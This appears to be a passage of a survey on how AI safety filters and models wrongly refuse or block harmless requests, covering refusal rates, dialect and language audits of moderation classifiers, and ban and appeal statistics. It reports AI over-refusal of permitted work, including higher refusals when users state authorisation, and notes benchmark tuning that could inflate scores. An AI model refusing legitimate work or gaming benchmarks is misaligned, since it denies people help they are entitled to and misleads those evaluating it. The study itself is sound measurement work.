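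The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models most often refused requests to secure a system's configuration (43.8%) or analyse malware (34.3%), and they refused no requests to analyse logs.

Requests that contained attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, and the rest 11.2%. The two groups contain different requests, and those with attack vocabulary may have asked for riskier things, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them. Removing a few suspicious words from a filter's training data would therefore not prevent most of these refusals.

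Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or similar signs of permission, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had a language model remove these statements, refusals of the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same, though the rewriting may have changed other details. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both attack vocabulary and a statement of permission, but the published figures suggest there were only around ten of these.

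*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that claims of legal authority also increased refusals by small models. In the follow-up to RefusalBench, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%, though the test used only 12 prompts.

Greater suspicion may be sensible when a request claims permission, since anyone can type such a claim. If attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, a request that claims it is more likely to be an attack. In the competition, only about 6% of requests from real defenders made this claim. Verified identity is much better evidence, because an attacker can't produce it just by adding a sentence.

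The 12.2% figure is probably too high. The researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases. In a check sample of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The correct overall rate can't be calculated from this sample, because it evidently contained far more refusals than the full data. The models also date from 2024, and the study tested the models' own refusals rather than an external filter.

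*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated purpose. The framework scores how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous and complex the action is, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. This would give benchmark writers a clearer standard for labelling dual-use requests, although people would still have to agree on the scores.

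### Separating the filter's blocks from the model's refusals

When researchers run a filter themselves, they can easily tell its blocks from the model's refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that such a filter replaces the answer with a fixed message. Researchers can count exact copies of that message as filter blocks, then look for the model's own refusals among the remaining answers. They can also do this with results they have already collected.

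In the November 2026 study by Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 27 harmless XSTest prompts went unanswered. The filter Jev blocked 24 of them and the language model refused the other three, so retraining the language model would have done little to reduce over-refusal.

The version with a second check on doubtful answers left fewer harmless prompts unanswered than the simple filter did at a threshold of 0.5. With its threshold raised to 0.765, the simple filter did equally well on harmless prompts and let through 33 harmful ones, compared with 40 for the version with the second check. Most of the second check's apparent benefit therefore came from blocking fewer prompts at the start. A researcher read the 13 answers that the second check had blocked and found that six were safe.

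Deployed products give similar results. Besides the OR-Bench results above, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that the input classifier on Claude Opus 5 blocked 517 (8.7%) of 5,914 public benchmark prompts labelled harmless.

The choice of harmless prompts can change which filter looks better. Zhang and colleagues tested two open filters on 100 harmful prompts, 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and 100 ordinary harmless prompts from the same benchmark. The columns for harmless prompts below are calculated from the gaps they published between the block rates.

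| Filter | Harmful blocked | Hard harmless blocked | Ordinary harmless blocked | J, hard | J, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100% | 78% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 10% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.80 |

WildGuard has the higher J on ordinary prompts but by far the lower J on hard prompts. A company running a general chatbot and one serving security engineers could reasonably choose different filters based on the same experiment.

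Some filters seem to react to the number of suspicious phrases in a prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing phrases typical of attempts to hijack an AI system. The filter Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such phrase and 10.6% of those with three. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so these errors are avoidable, at least on that test.

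### How far the labels can be trusted

Most large benchmarks now use language models as judges. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), an audit of 21 openly available models, used two judges to label about seven million answers. Across models, the judges' estimates of over-refusal were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but their estimates of harmful compliance, meaning harmful answers to harmful prompts, were much less so (0.356). One judge labeled 0.11% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to one set of prompts as harmful, and the other labeled 1.12%.

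A refusal is usually easy to recognize, but it is harder to tell whether a vague or hedged answer would help someone do harm. A benchmark's false positive rate is therefore probably more reliable than its miss rate. Al Hasan and Biswas tried to check the judges against a human reader on 50 cases where they disagreed, and report that the reader sided with one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41. Both figures can't be right, because the reader could agree with only one judge in each case.

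The audit also found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance, whereas Cui and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful prompts generally refuse more harmless ones too. The audit's result depends heavily on Airavata, a small Indian model that refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts but gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published OR-Bench figures is about −0.4, which suggests a modest trade-off but could be chance with so few models.

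Judges can make mistakes even when identifying refusals. In the RefusalBench follow-up, a replacement judge gave the label "unresponsive" to 58% of the answers it read, although many of them contained long technical explanations. Counting those labels as refusals made DeepSeek R1 appear to refuse 93% of prompts under one set of conditions, when the corrected figure was 15%. The team found the mistake by reading the answers.

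A prompt's label can also be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its filter's apparent false positives were prompts that arguably deserved a flag. Filter makers have an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the problem with OR-Bench's hard subset makes it plausible.

### From benchmark scores to real use

These false positive rates don't measure how often a product blocks real requests, because benchmark prompts are much harder than ordinary ones. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 filters and singled out PolyGuard-8B as one of the better balanced, with a miss rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 9.1% on prompts. A filter that blocked 9% of ordinary traffic would be unusable on a popular chatbot. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that two defences caused models to refuse less than 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage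 points.

To estimate the effect on real users, a developer would need to know how often users send requests like those in the benchmark. If a filter blocks 10% of such requests, and those requests make up one in 1,000 exchanges, it wrongly blocks 0.01% of traffic. If they make up half of a virologist's questions, it wrongly blocks 5% of that person's requests. The competition data is closer to real work than the other tests, but it covers only students at one event. Most of the tests use only English, and error rates may differ in other languages and dialects.

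These tests are also limited because researchers often test a model without the filters that ordinary users encounter. Al Hasan and Biswas ran the 21 models in their audit on their own computers, so their results describe only the models. RefusalBench used commercial services, and its results reflected Anthropic's filters, but a company may filter its app differently from the service it sells to developers.

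Developers can also tune their systems to a public benchmark. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a set of harmless training prompts whose 18 types closely match those in XSTest. They include words with two meanings, figures of speech, safe targets, definitions, historical events and the privacy of fictional characters. Training on these prompts may well make a model less sensitive to alarming words, but it would probably raise the XSTest score even if the model remained just as likely to refuse an unfamiliar question about virology.

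Tuning may already have affected the results of small experiments. Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose a threshold that limited refusals to at most 10% of the harmless prompts in one part of their data, but it led to refusals of 14% of the 100 harmless prompts they had set aside. A gap of that size could be due to chance, but a developer who reported only the first figure would probably understate the error.

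Keeping some prompts secret reduces this risk. RefusalBench withholds its 15 plainly harmful requests to prevent misuse, but publishes the other 141, including all 47 harmless ones. A developer could train a filter to allow those 47 and raise its J without helping scientists who work on proteins not covered by those requests.

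## Audits of moderation classifiers by dialect, language and group

For years, researchers have measured whether online hate speech filters make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and some have now applied the same methods to classifiers that screen chatbots.

### How an audit works

Auditors usually can't see inside a commercial filter, so in a group-wise audit they send it posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless and calculate its false positive rate and miss rate for each group. They can group the posts by who wrote them or by who they are about.

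Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a filter judges 1,000 posts from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless posts blocked | 160 | 40 |
| Harmful posts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful posts missed | 20 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 70% |

The filter makes 180 mistakes in each group, but it wrongly blocks harmless posts four times as often in group A. This can happen if the filter generally scores group A's posts higher, so that a single threshold is too strict for A and too lenient for B.

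Group-wise audits may find a gap between groups because one group's posts are harder to judge. A counterfactual audit avoids this problem by changing only the group a sentence names, or only its dialect, and comparing the scores. If "my neighbour is straight" scores 0.30 and "my neighbour is gay" scores 0.54, changing one word has moved a harmless sentence over a threshold of 0.5. The method works only if the rest of the meaning stays the same, which is hard to ensure when a sentence relies on a stereotype.

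### African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on about 100,000 labelled tweets. They used word choice to identify tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and tweets in what they called white-aligned English. The classifier was 81.4% accurate on the first group and 82.7% on the second, but its errors differed. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled abusive, it wrongly flagged 26.0% of those in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, it passed 4.2% of those in African American English, compared with 30.5% of the white-aligned ones.

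A classifier trained on another dataset was more accurate on tweets in African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). But among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. These errors had little effect on its accuracy on African American English because annotators had labelled nearly all of those tweets in the dataset offensive.

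Annotators contributed to the bias. Sap and colleagues asked people whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Among those who weren't told the dialect, 42.5% of answers were "yes", compared with 33.1% among those who were. An audit that relied on the original labels would count some biased classifications as correct.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) still found it in most of the tools tested.

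### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five services that websites use to screen comments: Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's, OpenAI's, and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The researchers sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets in which half the texts were hateful. The table gives results for HateXplain, a set of short posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), in which it is often implied.

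| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

OpenAI's service flagged too many harmless texts in one dataset and missed more than half the hate in the other, so an auditor who used only one dataset would have been misled. Hartmann and colleagues traced much of the problem to particular words. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised the scores of harmless texts that the service flagged, while words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts that it missed. The services also often flagged people for arguing against hate or using a reclaimed slur about themselves.

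The counterfactual part of the audit used 34 pairs of terms and about 35,000 pairs of sentences. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 compared with the majority term, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise of 0.24 would block a harmless sentence that otherwise scored between 0.26 and 0.5. Terms for Latino people, however, mostly scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

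The training data for such filters is a likely cause. In the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral term for a minority had been labelled hateful. A classifier trained on similar data could learn to treat the term itself as evidence of hate.

The two methods sometimes gave different results. From the group-wise audit, Hartmann and colleagues expected Google's service to score terms for Muslims much higher than their counterparts, but the swaps showed no such effect. The researchers suggest that related words they hadn't swapped, such as "Islam", may explain the difference.

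Some of the errors came from the threshold for flagging a text. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset, Perspective ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. But at the threshold used in the audit, it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts. Hartmann and colleagues want providers to give customers better advice on choosing a threshold.

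### The same request in five dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, varied the dialect instead of the group. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image requests in five dialects of English. The table shows results for OpenAI's Moderation API, a text classifier that developers can add to their own products, and NSFW-T, an open filter.

| Dialect | NSFW-T: harmless flagged | OpenAI: harmful caught |
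|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged nearly three times as many harmless requests in Chicano English as in standard English, while OpenAI's classifier missed more harmful requests in most of the dialects. It also missed more in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic. Its false positive rate stayed near 0.2%, or about five of the 2,400 harmless requests, so the test could not have detected a small difference in false positives between dialects.

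Kim and colleagues tested whether the filters were reacting to dialect or just to unusual spelling. They added typos to the standard requests until a language model's representation of the text had shifted as far as it did for the dialect. Typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so that filter seems to respond to the dialect itself. Kim and colleagues call the effect of typos negligible in general, but typos accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points that OpenAI's classifier lost in Jamaican English. Much of that loss may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar text of any kind.

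The researchers did not ask native speakers to check the rewritten requests. GPT-5.4's version of a dialect may exaggerate features that real speakers use sparingly, which could make the differences look larger than they are.

Kim and colleagues also tried adding dialect text to the training data. When they trained a classifier only on standard English, its false positive rate in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training examples were in the dialects, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. The test was easy, and most versions of the classifier were almost perfectly accurate on it, but the result suggests that a developer may not need much dialect text to reduce the problem.

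### Chatbot guard models in other languages

Guard models are openly available classifiers that screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested three guard models, a word list and an older toxicity classifier in eleven languages. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences. The hateful sentences contained no slurs or swearing, and the harmless ones resembled hate, for example by quoting it in order to object.

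| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard misses more than three-quarters of hateful content in Hindi but has its lowest false positive rate in that language. An audit that measured only over-blocking would therefore suggest that it treats Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard has unusually high rates of both false positives and missed hate in Arabic.

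The 8B model was far better than a much smaller version at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones in nine of the languages, but only slightly better in Arabic and no better in Hindi.

Comparing a filter's best and worst languages can mislead, because small samples produce a gap by chance. If a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and an auditor tests 100 sentences in each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the measured gap in misses was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance. The gap in false positives was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected. The model's misses clearly depend on the language, but this test gives no evidence that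 its false positives do.

These guard models are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, not hateful posts, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail at their usual task. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops moderation software, though they did not test its products.

Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, officially supports eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025). *SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing filter, tested Llama Guard 3 on two multilingual sets of prompts. About 95% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, but it caught only 58% of the harmful prompts in one set and 29% in the other. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a Llama Guard model flagged fewer than 10% of requests for misinformation in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30% to 50% or more in other languages. Many of those requests fit none of the categories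 that such filters are meant to block, so letting them through was not always a mistake by the filter's own policy, but that doesn't explain why the rate was so much lower in Igbo.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes how a language bias can arise. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful half of their training examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger, and scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. The developers fixed this by translating harmful and harmless examples together, into 46 languages. Their instructions for Hindi, however, require Devanagari and rule out Latin letters, the form in which Sabadin and colleagues found other guard models weakest.

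### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Two classifiers can have the same error rates and still block different people. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained one toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the publicly available original. On 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 disagreed.

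That figure grows with the number of versions, so the average disagreement between pairs, 8.3%, is more useful to a developer choosing between two. The two figures imply that about five versions disagreed with the other 30 on a typical disputed text. A vote among several versions would therefore make many decisions less dependent on chance, but it would cost more to run.

Some of the disputed texts were hard for people too, but the versions also disagreed on texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Disagreement was more common for texts attacking LGBTQ people (35%) than for those attacking women or men (30%). The versions would probably disagree less often on ordinary messages, because Gomez and colleagues chose difficult datasets. The original classifier was right on only 58% of the texts in one of them.

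A developer who has trained equally accurate versions of a classifier with different random seeds could reduce unfairness by choosing the one with the smallest gap between groups. But a user's harmless message may be blocked only because of the seed used, and any explanation based on the written policy would then be inaccurate.

### Disputed labels

An audit's results also depend on how its prompts were labelled. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators judged prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that PolyGuard's developers relied on heavily. Their judgement matched the original label for 72.5% of the prompts. They judged 15.2% to be harmful despite a safe label, and 12.3% to be safe despite a harmful label. In an audit based on the original labels, a filter that always agreed with these annotators would be marked wrong on more than a quarter of the prompts.

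AI annotators also disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, another safety dataset.

Hartmann and colleagues checked a sample of the errors they had counted. Of the texts OpenAI's service had apparently flagged by mistake, they judged 10% to be hateful and were unsure about 13%. Of the texts it had apparently missed, they judged 12% to be harmless and were unsure about 18%. So most of the apparent errors were real. The developers of HaloGuard, who have an interest in the result, say that most of their classifier's apparent misses were labelling mistakes.

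Sabadin and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing each filter with individual native speakers who had judged the same sentences. The filters were reliably worse than the speakers in 51 of 55 combinations of filter and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers judged 55% of the sentences labelled harmless to be hateful. Matching the speakers on those sentences is weak evidence that a filter works well, because the speakers did not accept the rule behind the labels.

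Disagreement among annotators can explain a high error rate in both groups more easily than a difference between them, because if annotators are equally divided about both groups' posts, the labels are similarly uncertain for both. But if annotators misread one dialect more often, as in the experiment by Sap and colleagues, the labels are biased in favour of one group. Counterfactual audits can show that a filter treats two versions of a sentence differently even if people disagree on the right decision.

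### What carries over to weapons and hacking filters

Auditors can easily apply these methods to the safety classifiers that filter AI models. They could ask the same harmless biology question in ten languages, or change only the country where the user claims to work, and count the classifier's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. RefusalBench already does something similar by keeping the task the same and changing the protein.

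Dialect effects may differ in size between hate speech filters and filters for weapons or hacking. Hate speech filters make errors partly because words for minorities, and words common in some dialects, appear often in abusive posts. A filter for weapons or hacking is less likely to learn that association, and the name of a toxin is the same in Jamaican English as in standard English. It may instead learn to associate technical vocabulary with harm, in which case people in a profession that uses that vocabulary would get the most false positives.

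Differences between languages seem more likely to also appear in filters for weapons or hacking, because they can arise whenever a developer has too few examples in a language or an unbalanced set. HaloGuard's policies cover chemical weapons and hacking as well as hate, though the false alarm its developers describe concerned small talk. None of the audits described here compared dialects or languages on a filter built specifically to block help with weapons or hacking, so they give no estimate of how large the differences would be on one.

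When a filter misses hate speech in Arabic, the main victims are probably people who read Arabic, but a missed request for help with a weapon could lead to victims anywhere. A developer of a weapons filter therefore has to care about the miss rate in the language where the filter performs worst, even if few of the developer's customers speak it.

Measuring false positives would require far more text than most of these audits used. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages in one language and 0.1% in another. An auditor would need roughly 47,000 harmless messages in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A developer could get them from a shadow deployment, but an outside auditor would probably have to compare languages on harmless benchmark questions that filters often block.

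## What live traffic, bans and appeals reveal

Unlike outside auditors, a developer has a continuous record of real requests and of what its classifier did with each one. It can count flags directly, estimate how many were correct by having people read a sample, and break the results down by topic, language or type of account. Finding out how much harm went unflagged is much harder. Companies publish only a small part of this information, mainly an occasional flag rate, some totals of bans and appeals, and the filings that European law requires.

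### Rates per query, per session and per user

If a classifier flags a share f of queries, and the flags are independent of each other, the share of n-query sessions that contain at least one flag is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

In its shadow deployment, Anthropic measured a flag rate of 0.05% per query. At that rate, about 5% of 100-query sessions would contain at least one flag.

Real flags tend to come in runs, because a flagged request stays in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The table's last column assumes the same total number of flags, but grouped in runs of five.

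| Queries in a session, or by one user | At least one flag, if independent | At least one flag, in runs of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 9.5% |

A company could therefore truthfully describe the same filter as affecting 0.05% of queries, 5% of long sessions or 39% of heavy users. Converting a per-user rate into a per-query rate is no easier. Suppose a company reports that its filter flagged 1% of users last week, and that each user sent 50 queries. If each flagged user had one flagged query, the filter flagged 0.02% of all queries. If each had ten, it flagged 0.2%.

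Some published figures don't have a clear unit. Anthropic said Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected roughly 0.03% of "traffic". That could be up to 3% of 100-request sessions if "traffic" meant requests, but only 0.03% if it meant sessions.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose 1% of queries are about biology, and a classifier flags 4% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. The overall flag rate is

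0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.05%.

Biology queries then account for about 80% of all flags. If flags are independent, a biologist who sends 100 work queries has a 98% chance of at least one flag, compared with 1% for someone who sends 100 queries about anything else.

Publishing a separate rate for biology would help, but it wouldn't show which users are flagged most. If one in every hundred of each user's queries were about biology, each user would have about a 5% chance of a flag per 100 queries. If all the biology queries came from full-time biologists, that small group would get most of the flags. To show the difference, the developer would have to publish how flags are spread across users as well as topics.

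The overall rate can also fall for a bad reason. In this example it drops to 0.03% if the developer halves the flag rate on biology, but also if half the biologists get tired of being blocked and move to another company's model.

OpenAI could publish rates by topic fairly easily, because the first stage of its monitor already labels conversations as biology or cybersecurity. Large customers could also measure part of this themselves. Anthropic marks each classifier block with a special stop reason, so a university that keeps its own logs could count how often the classifier blocks its biologists.

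### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes totals for account bans, a harsher measure. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, and the reversals equal about 0.4% of bans.

The false positive rate is the number of wrongly banned accounts divided by the number of all harmless accounts. Neither percentage is this rate, and Anthropic's page doesn't give either of the numbers needed to calculate it.

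The appeals allow a rough estimate of how many bans were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 were. If the 3.5% of banned users who appealed were typical of the rest, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The larger figure is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. The smaller one is probably too low, because some innocent users will have given up or opened a new account. With a hypothetical 100 million harmless accounts, these figures would give false positive rates of 1.2% and 0.04% respectively.

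Anthropic could narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If 10% of those bans were wrong, reviewing 1,000 would estimate the share to within about two percentage points.

Even a precise error rate for bans would be a poor measure of how well the filters for weapons and hacking work. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its consumer or commercial terms and for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve, and it doesn't say how many bans had each cause. Someone banned for their location may never have triggered a content filter. A biologist whose questions keep going to a weaker model may lose hours of work but keep the account, and so not be counted in the ban totals.

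Anthropic does break down its child safety reports by detection method. In the same six months, it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. A similar breakdown of bans would show how many began with a classifier's flag.

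### Comparing periods

The table compares the latest figures with those that Anthropic (2026) published for late 2025 and Anthropic (2025) for late 2024.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
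| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

Between the last two rows, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have wrongly banned many accounts in a single sweep and later reversed those bans. The totals fit all three explanations, and some reversals may concern bans from an earlier period.

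The meaning of a ban may also have changed, so the earliest totals may leave out some kinds of ban. In 2025, Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026, the description also covered its terms of service and its rule on supported countries. This change can't explain the jump in 2026, because the same description applies to both of the last two rows.

Success rates elsewhere vary even more. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, gives users the right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that hears complaints about social media, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, as RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints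 to social media appeals body* reported. Some of those rulings were made by default because the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

The success rate of appeals depends on who appeals, what they lost and who reviews the case, as well as on how often the original decision was wrong. These numbers therefore don't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate than the platforms' decisions.

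### Filings under European law

The DSA also requires companies to report on how they moderate content, but the AI companies' filings cover only part of what their classifiers do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and includes only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law. Anthropic notes that the official template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.

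OpenAI's filing for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, and when it takes several actions over one piece of content, it counts each separately. Comparing OpenAI's suspensions with Anthropic's bans would therefore mean comparing some warnings with closed accounts. OpenAI's separate *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide counts of government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but no totals for bans or appeals.

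The law also asks for indicators of accuracy and error. In response, OpenAI's filing for 2024 said that a new version of its moderation classifier scored 42% better on an internal test. The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A 42% improvement could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.70 to 0.99. A classifier scoring 0.71 would still make many mistakes, while one scoring 0.99 would make almost none. Neither score would show how often the classifier errs at the threshold OpenAI uses.

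Large social media platforms do report error rates, but a system can have high accuracy while missing most violations. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' filings for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of 0.15%. These figures imply that about 1.1% of the content broke the rules and that the automated system caught roughly one violation in 670. A system that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9% accurate. Facebook reported a rounded accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%.

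YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition or a reporting error. For advertisements, the company reported 99.96%.

The platforms must also give these figures for each of the 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered them all. Figures for each language would help auditors look for the gaps that Sabadin and colleagues found in guard models.

Trujillo and colleagues checked some of the totals against a public EU database, where platforms must also enter each decision. Facebook reported 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, and the database contained 184 million. YouTube reported 30 million for user content, but the database contained only 170,000. Anthropic publishes no such case-by-case record of its worldwide bans, so outsiders can't check them the same way.

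### Estimating what the classifier missed

None of these filings shows how much harmful chatbot use goes unflagged. Users could report some of it, but a report helps only if somebody acts on it. In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent 20 reports of harmful answers about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders through OpenAI's web form. OpenAI responded to one, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test used one account on one day, and OpenAI may have read reports that it didn't answer.

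A developer can look for misses itself by having people read exchanges that the classifier let through. Since a small random sample would contain almost no harmful ones, the developer can divide traffic into bands by the classifier's score, sample the higher bands more heavily, and weight the results back to all traffic:

estimated misses = Σ_b N_b × (h_b / n_b).

The sum runs over the unflagged bands. N_b is the number of exchanges in band b, n_b is the number that reviewers read, and h_b is the number they judge harmful.

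The table shows an invented example with 100 million exchanges.

| Score band | Exchanges | Read | Found harmful | Exchanges each find represents | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 5 million | 5,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Lowest | 94.85 million | 10,000 | 1 | 9,485 | 9,485 |

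The developer would estimate 12,485 misses against 5,000 harmful exchanges caught, for a recall of about 29%. A single exchange in the lowest band accounts for three-quarters of the estimated misses. The recall estimate would be 63% if the reviewers had not drawn that exchange, and 19% if they had drawn a second missed exchange from the same band. The 95% interval for the lowest band alone runs from about 240 to 53,000 misses, which puts recall between 8% and 61%.

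Reading more exchanges would narrow the interval, but slowly. If the rates in the table were right, reviewers would get the most precise estimate by spending about 90% of their reading in the three unflagged bands on the lowest one. This would be tedious and expensive, because they would read about 10,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one.

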